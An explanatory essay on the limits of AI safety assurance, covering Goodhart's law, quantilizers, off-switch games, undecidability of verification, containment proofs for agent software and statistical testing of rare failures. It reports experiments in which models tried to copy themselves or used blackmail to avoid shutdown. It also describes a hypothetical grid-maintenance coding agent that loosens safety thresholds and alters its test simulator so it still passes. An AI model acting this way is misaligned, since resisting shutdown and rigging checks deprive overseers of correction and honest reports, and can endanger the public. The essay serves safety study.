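Here p is the highest chance, over all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring that outcome about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer among all possible outcomes. In a simplified version of the model, if one outcome in a thousand is safe, p is one in a billion, and the agent must end up safe at least half the time, then D is about 4 bits and the minimum is about 4 billion bits. That is far more yes-or-no judgements than people could give by hand, but it is only half a gigabyte. Language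 models are trained on more text than that, although most of it isn't about what people want.

Marklund and colleagues expect much larger numbers, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes, because they think specifying even one outcome might take terabytes. Nobody has measured how rare safe outcomes are, so it is hard to say which figure is closer. The basic theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement would probably still be very large.

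### From an imperfect objective to loss of control

Maier and colleagues combine both kinds of error into an argument that continued optimisation of general-purpose AI leads to loss of control. They start from the fact that training never fully achieves its objective. The shortfall is the sum of three errors, none of which can be negative:

shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

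Approximation error arises because a finite model can't represent the ideal solution, estimation error because the data are limited, and optimisation error because training stops before it finds the best available model. It is hard to dispute that these errors occur, but they show only that a model falls short of the ideal to some degree. Chess programs, for example, have all three errors and still beat every human player.

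The next premise is that the objective itself doesn't capture what the developer intends. This also seems safe to assume, because human preferences are vague and depend on context, and people disagree with one another.

Maier and colleagues analyze Goodhart's law by treating the proxy score as the true value plus a gap, and asking what happens when a developer selects only the highest scorers. The top scorers are good if the true value is sometimes very large and the gap never is. If only the gap is sometimes very large, the top scorers are mostly errors, and stricter selection eventually achieves nothing. In the worst case, which they call "strong Goodhart", stricter selection makes the true value fall, possibly without limit. These results come from two earlier papers and cover specific families of probability distributions.

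Nobody can determine in advance which regime applies, because that would require a mathematical description of the true goal. Maier and colleagues conclude that the worst regime is "a plausible default" for general-purpose AI, since the gap can grow in any respect that the proxy ignores. This is probably the weakest step in their argument, because not knowing how large the gap can get is a good reason for caution but isn't evidence that the worst regime is the usual one.

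The argument also depends on "instrumental convergence", the idea that capable agents with almost any goal will tend to preserve themselves, acquire resources and resist correction, because doing so helps them achieve the goal. Maier and colleagues support this with controlled experiments in which models tried to copy themselves elsewhere or used blackmail to avoid shutdown. They also cite philosophers, including David Thorstad, who dispute that such behaviour is inevitable. The last premise is that agents that resist correction will at some point become better at resisting than people are at containing them.

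The conclusion follows only if all of these premises hold. But optimizing an imperfect objective past the point where it matches what people want is enough to cause ordinary harm, such as the city's neglected water supply, even if no system ever resists correction.

Maier and colleagues recommend limiting optimisation, either by stopping training early or by restricting the model's capacity. Their own argument makes this limit hard to set, because it implies that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

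### Optimising less

Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer", proposed in 2016, limits optimisation more precisely. It starts from a range of actions that people trust on the whole, such as those a competent employee might take, ranks them by the proxy, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If a share ε of the original actions is bad, the chance of picking a bad one is at most ε/q.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. Suppose there are 10,000 apples and the rotten one scores highest on the proxy. A system that always takes the top scorer will take the rotten apple every time, but one that picks at random from the top 1 percent will take it one time in a hundred.

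A quantilizer needs a trusted range of actions to start from, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where that range would come from. Someone must also choose the cut-off. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) left unresolved when an agent could adjust the cut-off itself.

Even with both, a quantilizer only limits the damage from a bad proxy and doesn't correct for what the proxy omits. Suppose the city's trusted range is every possible division of the money, all equally likely, and the system picks at random from the tenth that spends most on hospitals. The average value is 1.25. This is much better than the unlimited loss from maximising x, but worse than the average of 2.61 from choosing at random among all the divisions.

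Marklund and colleagues prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer can give, some combination of proxy and optimisation level will do better than an agent with no information. The theorem doesn't include a method for finding that level. In practice, developers approximate it by stopping training early or by keeping the model close to what it was before they trained it on rewards.

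Shah and colleagues expect that making an agent optimise less in everything it does would reduce its performance too much to be worthwhile. They also discuss limiting how far ahead the agent has a reason to plan, by training it with an overseer's approval of its actions instead of rewards for distant outcomes. In experiments, this prevented language-model agents from learning to cheat through a series of steps, including on a programming task. An agent could still do harm with a single step that the overseer wrongly approves.

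### Asking before acting

A system that isn't sure what people want has a reason to ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that treats a person's decision to switch it off as evidence about its true objective. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth −2 on average and switching off is worth 0. If the person always recognises a bad action, asking the person first is worth 6 on average, because the action goes ahead only when it is good.

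People make mistakes, however. If the robot is 95 percent sure that the action is good, acting immediately is worth 8.5. Asking a person who gives the wrong answer with probability e is worth

0.95 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.05 × 20 × e = 9.5 − 10.5e

This is less than 8.5 once e exceeds about 0.095. So if the person errs one time in ten, a robot that maximises expected value won't ask. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) revises the model to describe the exchange between robot and person more accurately. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), many researchers have found it hard to design agents that are both useful and willing to be shut down.

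The robot also has to be unsure about the right things. If the city's budget system gave no weight to the possibility that water matters, it might ask which hospital to fund first, but it would never ask whether to cut the water budget. As a system learns, it becomes more confident and has less reason to ask, even if what it has learned is wrong.

### Correcting the objective along the way

People usually revise the objectives they set. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore extend their model so that a person can check the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, change it or switch the robot off. The ability to intervene doesn't guarantee any benefit by itself. In the worst case, the robot ruins an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes, and the only safe choice is to switch the robot off immediately.

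If the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough, the person can list whichever attributes matter most at that moment, and true value will rise until the next check. When the city spends 2 units on hospitals and 8 on water, an extra unit is worth about 1/2 if spent on hospitals and 1/8 if spent on water, so the person should list hospitals. At 5 units each, an extra unit is worth the same on either, and the robot should stop. If it overshoots by 1 unit before the next check, true value falls only from 3.22 to 3.18, but if it overshoots by 4.9 units, true value falls to −0.01.

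Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a different list and one more restriction on the robot lead to the best possible state. At each check, the person lists the attribute that matters most at that moment and the one that matters least. The robot then shifts resources between those two and leaves every unlisted attribute unchanged until the next check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this would be difficult to build because the unlisted attributes are numerous and mostly unknown.

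Correction also depends on the person seeing what has gone wrong. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on keeping outages low and passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce shutdowns and modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. An operator who checks the figures every day would see fewer outages and every test passed. Once someone discovers what the agent did, they can change the reward to rule it out, but by then the grid may already have had a catastrophic blackout.

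## What proof and verification cannot establish

The grid operator learned too late that the coding agent had loosened the safety thresholds. Before the agent's code ran, engineers could have tried to prove mathematically that it would never loosen a threshold. Engineers already prove some software correct, including parts of operating systems, but there are limits on how far such proofs can extend to an AGI.

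### No checker can judge every program

The most commonly cited limit comes from the halting problem, the problem of finding a method that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no such method exists. Suppose someone claims to have written one, called H. A programmer can then write a program that runs a copy of H on the program's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. The program loops forever if H predicts that it will finish, and otherwise it finishes, so H's prediction is wrong either way.

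Running a program and watching it can show that it finishes, but not that it never will. If it is still running after a year, it might finish the next day or never.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to almost any question about what programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no method can correctly sort all programs into the two groups. The theorem doesn't apply to facts about a program's text, such as its length. One example in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) is whether an AI agent will ever take an action outside its allowed set.

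Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied these results to AI systems far more intelligent than people. They describe a program that first runs some other program, T, in isolation and then harms people if T ever finishes. The combined program is harmful exactly when T halts, so a perfect harm checker would also solve the halting problem. Their argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

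1. The system can run any program.
2. Whether it is safe depends on how it behaves.
3. A safety checker must be right about every program and must always finish.
4. Therefore no such checker exists.

The mathematics is sound, and most of it is old. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, traces the core of the argument to Rice. Alfonseca and colleagues added the first premise and the assumption that at least one operation available to the system harms people. They also set a demanding standard for containment, which must stop the system whenever it would do harm and let it run otherwise. Locking the system up permanently would prevent the harm but wouldn't meet this standard.

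### Why evidence can confirm harm but not safety

A checker can fail by missing unsafe programs or by failing to clear safe ones. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, an unreviewed preprint, treats these two failures separately. In the paper's setup, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. Every verdict needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. The simplest rule forbids one operation, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe.

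The gatekeeper can certify that a program breaks this rule by giving the step at which it opens the safe, since anyone can run the program to that step and check. A gatekeeper that ran every program for longer and longer would eventually catch every unsafe one. But running a program can never show that it is safe, because a program that has kept the safe closed for a million steps may open it on the next.

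One of Pérez-Acle's examples uses Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes (8 = 3 + 5, for example). Nobody has proved or refuted it. The example program goes through the even numbers in order and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is short and easy to read, but it keeps the safe closed only if the conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, and the program passed every test Pérez-Acle gave it, up to a million steps. To certify that it never opens the safe, a gatekeeper would need a proof of the conjecture.

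The abstract's claim that "no safe program can be cleared for good" goes too far. A program whose code contains no instruction to open the safe is plainly safe, and the paper treats it as safe. The theorem rules out only a rulebook that certifies *all* the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones.

Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook, and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook never certifies an unsafe program, it can't issue this certificate, because the program would then open the safe. The search never succeeds and the safe stays closed, so the program is safe but has no certificate. Someone could add the program to the rulebook as a special case, but the longer rulebook would fail to certify a new safe program built in the same way.

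For some rules, a gatekeeper can't even confirm every violation. One of Pérez-Acle's rules requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives. If the program has published a line for one memo and nothing yet for the other, it may have leaked the secret or may just be slow. Another rule requires the program to answer every customer eventually. A customer who is still waiting might get an answer later, and answering one customer doesn't guarantee that the program will answer the next.

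Pérez-Acle advises wording a requirement so that the program can satisfy it by visibly doing something. "Call the audit service before writing any data" is one such requirement, because once the program has made the call, nothing it does later can undo that. Many of the requirements people care about most, such as never causing a blackout, are hard to rewrite this way.

### Checking with a time limit

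A gatekeeper might only need to know whether a program opens the safe within T steps. It can always find out by running the program for T steps in a sandbox, but this can be slow. Pérez-Acle adapts Turing's trick by writing a program that runs the gatekeeper on its own code and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. If the verdict arrives with enough steps left for the program to do this, the verdict is wrong. A gatekeeper that is never wrong must therefore take roughly T steps on some programs, so in the worst case, reading code in advance can't be much faster than running it in a sandbox.

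Pérez-Acle tested this on eight gatekeepers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the gatekeeper that simulated the program for the full limit was right every time. The other seven, including one that simulated it for half the limit, were always wrong about the program written to defeat them.

Short tests did much better on programs that nobody had designed to defeat them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths, and 1.6 percent of them were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2 percent of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test 2.9 percent and a 32-step test 0.2 percent. A 64-step test missed two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

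This gives some reassurance about accidents, but much less about code from a capable AI system, which writes programs for a purpose and might have a reason to write one that passes the test. Longer programs also took longer to go wrong. Among the unsafe programs, 99 percent of the shortest had opened the safe by step 3, but the longest didn't reach that share until step 21. Pérez-Acle also excluded programs whose behaviour the study's methods couldn't determine, and those could include some that misbehave only after a very long delay.

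### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

A gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program correctly, because it can refuse some safe ones. Suppose O is the set of programs it is obliged to admit, P is the set of all safe programs, and A is the set it actually admits. It needs

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

The gatekeeper must admit every program in O, the set it is obliged to admit, and none outside P, the set of safe programs. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when there is a set A that contains O and lies within P, and a program can always determine in finite time whether something belongs to A. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, A needs only a procedure that eventually confirms each of its members. The gatekeeper can't succeed if it must admit every safe program, because A would then have to equal P, and P has no such procedure.

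A simple version would admit only programs that load one number and return it, but more useful versions already exist. The Linux operating system has a verifier for small extension programs, called eBPF programs, that admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest. Another method, proof-carrying code, requires the supplier of a program to include a proof that it is safe. Checking such a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

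The gatekeeper also rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured how often this happens for very small machines, where exact answers are available, using a crude rule that admits only machines with no forbidden operations. The rule admitted 71.9 percent of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3 percent of those with five. A more precise rule would reject fewer safe machines, but no rule can avoid the problem completely for programs in general.

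### Whether the premises hold for real systems

A developer needs an answer about one AI system, not a checker that works on every program. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. Developers can also make a system easier to reason about, for instance by designing it not to execute arbitrary subroutines.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They say that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling, and that a system meant to help with epidemics or poverty couldn't do its job under such restrictions. This worry is reasonable, because an AI agent that writes and runs its own code can already run almost any program and would be much less useful without that ability.

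However, a system that can run any program can't necessarily do every kind of harm. A computer with no network connection can run any program that fits in its memory, but it can't send an email. The first premise therefore supports the conclusion only if a program running on the system can perform the harmful operation. Designers can try to prevent that operation without predicting what the system will compute.

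Real computers also have finite memory, so the halting problem doesn't strictly apply to them. Melo and colleagues point out in a journal article that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops. If the input is L bits long, a checker could try all 2ᴸ inputs and see whether a "judge" function approves of every output. This always gives an answer, but for an input of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each, the number of cases has more than 2,400 digits.

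Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from parts that engineers have already proved safe. Alternatively, the system can run a judge on each output and substitute a harmless reply whenever the judge rejects it. This works for any network that always halts, but it takes extra computing time and may replace some useful answers. It also depends entirely on the judge, which, like any specification, can be incomplete.

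The guarantee can be lost when developers turn the network into an agent, because an agent calls the network repeatedly and the loop might never end even though each call does. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of rounds. The judge also has to evaluate the sequence of messages as a whole. If it checks each message separately, it might approve a series of messages that each disclose one customer's address and together disclose the whole customer list.

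Guaranteed halting isn't enough on its own to verify that a program is safe for every input, though Melo and colleagues sometimes write as if it were. Consider a program that takes an even number greater than 2 and checks whether it is the sum of two primes. If it isn't, the program opens a safe that should stay locked. The program always halts, because it has only finitely many pairs of primes to try, but proving that it never opens the safe would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproven. Melo and colleagues' example can be checked exhaustively because its input also has a fixed length.

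*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), another unreviewed preprint, answers Melo and colleagues with a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot. Trakhtenbrot proved, roughly, that no procedure can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations.

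This is mathematically correct, but it doesn't refute the claim about a single system. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can settle the question for one fixed finite structure, and a power company runs a particular system on particular machines. He wants the wider guarantee because a system that rewrites itself might become something new, which is a different problem from checking a system that stays the same.

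For a fixed system, the more serious obstacle is the amount of computation required. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has roughly 10⁴⁴ positions. Each has a correct answer, but no computer could work through them all. Even a machine with only 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ possible states, and a computer that examined a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

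These figures describe brute force, which engineers avoid when they can. For example, they prove that a loop never exceeds its limit by reasoning about its structure, without listing every state. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no fast method will work for the hardest specifications, under a standard assumption in computer science, but he acknowledges that not every specification is that hard. So verifying a fixed system is not strictly impossible, because the system is finite, but whether a proof is practical depends on the design and on what engineers want to prove.

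### Whether safe systems are vanishingly rare

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), also an unreviewed preprint, makes the stronger claim that developers couldn't find a safe system in the first place. A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Yao states that, among all possible settings of the parameters, the safe ones have measure zero. Measure generalises length, area and volume. A line on a sheet of paper has zero area, so a randomly thrown dart with an infinitely fine tip would have no chance of hitting it.

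The first step of the paper's proof sketch is that a small change to the parameters can always make a safe network unsafe. The second is that the safe settings therefore contain no solid region and so have no volume. Neither step is valid in general.

One example is a network with a single parameter, w, that outputs w × x, or zero if that is negative, for inputs x between 0 and 1. If an output of 1 or more is harmful, the network is safe for every w below 1, which is a whole stretch of the number line. A small change to w leaves the network safe at w = 0.5 and can make it unsafe only when w is already close to 1. The second step fails because a set can contain no solid region and still fill almost all the space. The irrational numbers between 0 and 1 contain no unbroken interval, since there are fractions between any two of them, but their total length is 1.

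Yao could avoid the first counterexample by assuming that safety depends on facts about the world that no network can represent, and parts of the paper suggest as much. The scarcity of safe networks would then follow from that assumption, which would need its own defence.

Tolerating a small error makes a large difference. Yao sampled 50,000 very simple decision rules at random and found that 186 of them, or 0.372 percent, had a hazard probability below 0.01. Developers don't choose networks at random, so the rarity of low-hazard rules in a random sample doesn't show that they are hard to find.

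Yao also argues that checking remains intractable when people allow a small error, but the theorem requires the tolerance to be smaller than the smallest possible non-zero error rate, so it allows no errors at all. A system with 30 yes-or-no inputs has about 1.07 billion input combinations. If all are equally likely, one bad combination gives an error rate of about 0.93 in a billion, so a tolerance of one in a billion is already too large for the theorem to apply. The smallest possible error rate falls with every additional input, so the theorem applies to a smaller range of tolerances as systems become more complex. Yao concludes the opposite, that a tolerance of one in a billion is within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system.

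Alfonseca and colleagues make the more careful claim that, in the best case, people will have to live with an error rate that can be arbitrarily small but never zero. Yao calculates that a system with an error rate of one in a billion, making 1,000 decisions a second, would fail every 11.6 days, or about 31 times a year. That would be tolerable if each failure delayed an email, but not if each one caused a catastrophe. In either case, someone would still have to show that the error rate is one in a billion.

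### A proof is about a model of the world

The limits so far concern whether anyone can find a proof. Even with one, engineers have to ask how well the mathematics matches the world. This is clearest in "Guaranteed Safe AI", the proposal that Großmann doubted. In the version by Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), the world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets its safety specification in that model. It can also produce an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

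Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam. According to the world model, rain and rivers raise the water by at most 3 metres a day, and open gates lower it by 4. The specification requires that the water never rise above 100 metres. The water starts below 95 metres, and each morning the system opens the gates if the level is 95 metres or more and closes them otherwise.

The proof is short. If the gates are closed, the water starts the day below 95 metres and ends it below 98. If they are open, the level falls by at least 1 metre. The water therefore always stays below 98 metres, comfortably within the limit. The proof covers every rainfall pattern the model allows, including those nobody has ever seen.

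Then a smaller dam upstream breaks and the water rises by 6 metres in a day. If it started at 94.9 metres, it ends at 100.9 and goes over the top. The proof is still correct, because it does not cover a day when the water rises that much. The same would happen over a few rainy days if a fallen tree jammed the gates shut.

A proof therefore limits the total risk only in combination with some estimate of how good the model is:

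P(harm) ≤ P(harm, if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong)

A verifier might show that the chance of failure is at most one in a million a year if the model used in the proof is correct. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters, the upper limit on the total chance of failure is about one in a thousand. Lowering the proven limit to one in a billion would hardly change that total. The estimate of the chance that the model is wrong comes from hydrology and maintenance records, or from somebody's judgement, and is usually the less reliable of the two numbers.

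For a dam, engineers can probably make the second term small. They need only a cautious upper limit on how fast the water can rise, not a complete theory of the weather. A cautious limit means the operator must keep the reservoir lower than would otherwise be necessary, but it lets engineers use a simple model of a complicated world.

Cautious limits are harder to find for a system that designs medicines or advises governments. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules that a verifier could work from. Even if they did, a prediction would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which nobody has for a human body or a national economy. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, points out that researchers don't know the function of much of the body's RNA and that some proofs would require quantum chemistry far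 beyond current methods. It compares the requirements of some proposals to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

AI may soon make proofs much easier to write. That would help with the first term in the formula, most of all for software, whose behaviour programmers can describe exactly. Proofs wouldn't reveal what an unknown strand of RNA does, though AI might also speed up the laboratory work that could. *Formal Verification is Overrated* takes a similar view. The speaker broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of AI systems themselves.

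### Proving things about the software around the AI

A proof can depend less on a world model if it covers a smaller part of the world. An AI agent acts through ordinary software that carries out its requests, such as "read this file". *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, verifies this software and assumes nothing about the AI except that its requests take one of the allowed forms. The proof covers any sequence of such requests.

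This avoids the problem Rice's theorem creates. Nobody has to work out what the AI will compute, because the proof covers every request the AI could make. The proof also holds regardless of whether the AI is aligned or how intelligent it is.

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a small open framework for building agents, using four kinds of action. They proved that the software lets the agent read files only inside its own workspace, use only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. Language models wrote the specification and the proof, and a program called Dafny checked them in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per part. The system is tiny compared with a commercial agent framework, and Moon and Varshney say the next test is whether the method works for interfaces with dozens of actions.

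The guarantee depends on what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, meaning that everything the agent does to the outside world passes through the verified software. An agent that found a flaw in the operating system could bypass that software. They mention Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and let ordinary programs gain privileges they shouldn't have had. Their proof doesn't cover hardware faults either, so they recommend running the verified software inside a sandbox.

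The proof also doesn't establish whether a permitted action is harmful. Suppose a hospital's agent is allowed to read a patient's file and reply to the doctor. The verified software can stop the agent from opening other patients' files, but not from recommending the wrong dose, because a true reply and a false one are the same kind of action. Moon and Varshney explicitly place honesty and manipulation outside the method's scope.

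The strength of the guarantee also depends on how narrow the interface is. If one of the permitted actions is "run any command on this computer", a proof that the agent uses only permitted actions rules out almost nothing. Developers who want a strong guarantee have to give the agent fewer abilities, so safety still conflicts with usefulness. But they can choose which abilities to restrict without understanding the model's internals.

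The experiments also produced a proof that gave no protection. Moon and Varshney normally prevent the language model from seeing the software's code while it writes the safety rules, so that the rules don't just describe what the code already does, but in a comparison they let it see the code. For one agent, the rule template had no field for the kind of data the agent handled, and the language model left the nearest field empty. The rule then required every item in an empty list to be safe, which is true whatever the agent does. The specification passed all three checks that Moon and Varshney had designed to catch bad specifications, and Dafny accepted the proof.

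## What testing cannot establish about rare failures

Engineers who can't prove that an AI system is safe can still run it many times and count the failures. This works well for frequent failures, but measuring rare ones takes far more trials, and the trials have to resemble the system's real use.

### How much testing a low failure rate requires

Suppose a system has passed n independent trials without a failure. If each trial has a chance p of failing, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers conventionally rule out any value of p that would make the clean run less than 5 percent likely. The largest value they can't rule out is the solution of

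(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without a failure, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. After 300 clean trials the rate could still be 1 in 100, and after 3 million it could still be 1 in a million. The 95 percent confidence level means that if the true rate were above 3/n, at least 95 in 100 tests of n trials would produce a failure.

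Testing can be measured in hours of operation instead of trials. Aviation engineers commonly require that a failure that could bring down an airliner happen no more than about once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine. Ten thousand machines running day and night would need 34 years. A single failure during testing would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. This figure assumes that nobody changes the software, because a repair can add new faults.

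Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical testing can't measure reliability at this level. They also found that extrapolating from how quickly engineers find and fix faults doesn't avoid the problem. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking how much a clean record should change a person's beliefs. For someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate, the chance that a system with t clean hours behind it will run for another s hours is

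t/(t + s)

Judged by the test alone, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about one chance in a million of running for another billion. An engineer who finishes the test confident that the system will run for another billion hours must have been nearly confident of it beforehand, because of the design or experience with similar systems.

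In *Driving to Safety*, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for a hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. A company with a large commercial fleet can collect mileage much faster, but only by involving the public in the test.

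### What scale does to a small failure rate

AI developers can run trials faster than carmakers, since a chat request takes seconds and a data centre can process many at once, but use grows just as easily. Suppose people send a system 60 billion requests a week and one in a billion causes a failure, which makes about 60 failures a week. Showing in advance that the rate is this low would take 3 billion trials without a failure, as many requests as the system would receive in its first eight and a half hours of use. Someone would also have to judge all 3 billion answers correctly. A test of 3 million requests is more realistic, but even if it found no failures, it would rule out only rates above one in a million, so up to 60,000 failures a week would still be possible. This is the arithmetic behind Großmann's warning that rare failures add up.

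Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse the same request thousands of times and then comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but to 74 percent at least once when they sampled 10,000 replies to each request.

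The number of failures also isn't enough to estimate the harm, because some failures are far worse than others. Sixty failures a week is 3,120 a year. Suppose nearly all of them cost $100 to fix, but one in 10,000 blacks out a region at a cost of $5 billion. The average failure then costs about $500,100, almost all of it from an event that happens roughly once every three years. A tester who collected a thousand failures would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing only the cheap kind. A developer who then eliminated half of the cheap failures could truthfully report half as many failures, but the expected harm would barely change.

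### Situations nobody has met yet

A tester may also want to know how often a system will meet a kind of situation that never came up in testing. This is the problem that unknown situations pose for carmakers under ISO 21448. I. J. Good published a partial answer in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes. If a record contains N observations, and N₁ kinds appear in it exactly once, then

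chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ N₁/N

We can see why by removing one observation at random. Its kind will be missing from the rest only if that observation was the only example, which is true of N₁ of the N observations.

For example, an electricity company might log 20,000 disturbances on its grid, with 40 causes that occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next disturbance has a new cause is then 40/20,000, or one in 500. If the grid has 50 disturbances a day, one with a new cause should turn up about every ten days.

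This is useful because nobody has to list the missing causes, but the estimate can be misleading. If every cause in the log had occurred at least twice, the estimate would be zero, even though a cause behind one disturbance in a million would probably be missing from a log of 20,000. The estimate also depends on how the company sorts the log. Few causes will look new if it files everything from lightning to ice under "weather", but nearly all of them will if it treats each combination of place, hour and temperature as a separate cause. Good and Turing's method also assumes that future disturbances come from the same mix as past ones, which may not hold after the company connects a new kind of power station. Finally, the method estimates how often new causes will appear, but not whether they will be harmless or bring down the grid.

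### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test without failures is more informative if testers can measure how close each trial came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this by calculating, for each request, the probability p that a language model would produce a particular harmful output. They then studied how the highest probability in a set of requests grows as the set gets larger. To do so, they converted each probability into a score:

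ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods, suggests that the highest scores will often lie near a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to the number of requests expected in use. If the scores follow this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The table shows an invented example in which it halves each time.

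| Number of requests | −ln p for the riskiest request | Chance that this request causes a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 8.9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A tester who tried each of 1,000 requests once would probably see no failure, but the line would imply that at least one request in 100,000 is likely to fail about one time in seven.

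In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. Another AI model wrote the requests, which asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. This is impressive for predicting events that the test never produced. But 90,000 requests is far fewer than 60 billion, and although Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions, they didn't test it at that scale.

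The method also assumes that the test requests and the real ones come from the same source. Even when they do, a small test may contain no example of a rare and dangerous kind of request, so the line describes only the ordinary kinds. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user requests that a dataset had marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they used 250 requests to forecast this probability for the riskiest of another 2,050, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

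To remedy this, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its riskiest requests follow the line, while preventing it from matching the forecast simply by becoming riskier. This reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about three on the toxic requests, and about sixty in a game where the model had to keep a password secret. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They warn that training against a measure of risk can make the measure less reliable, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

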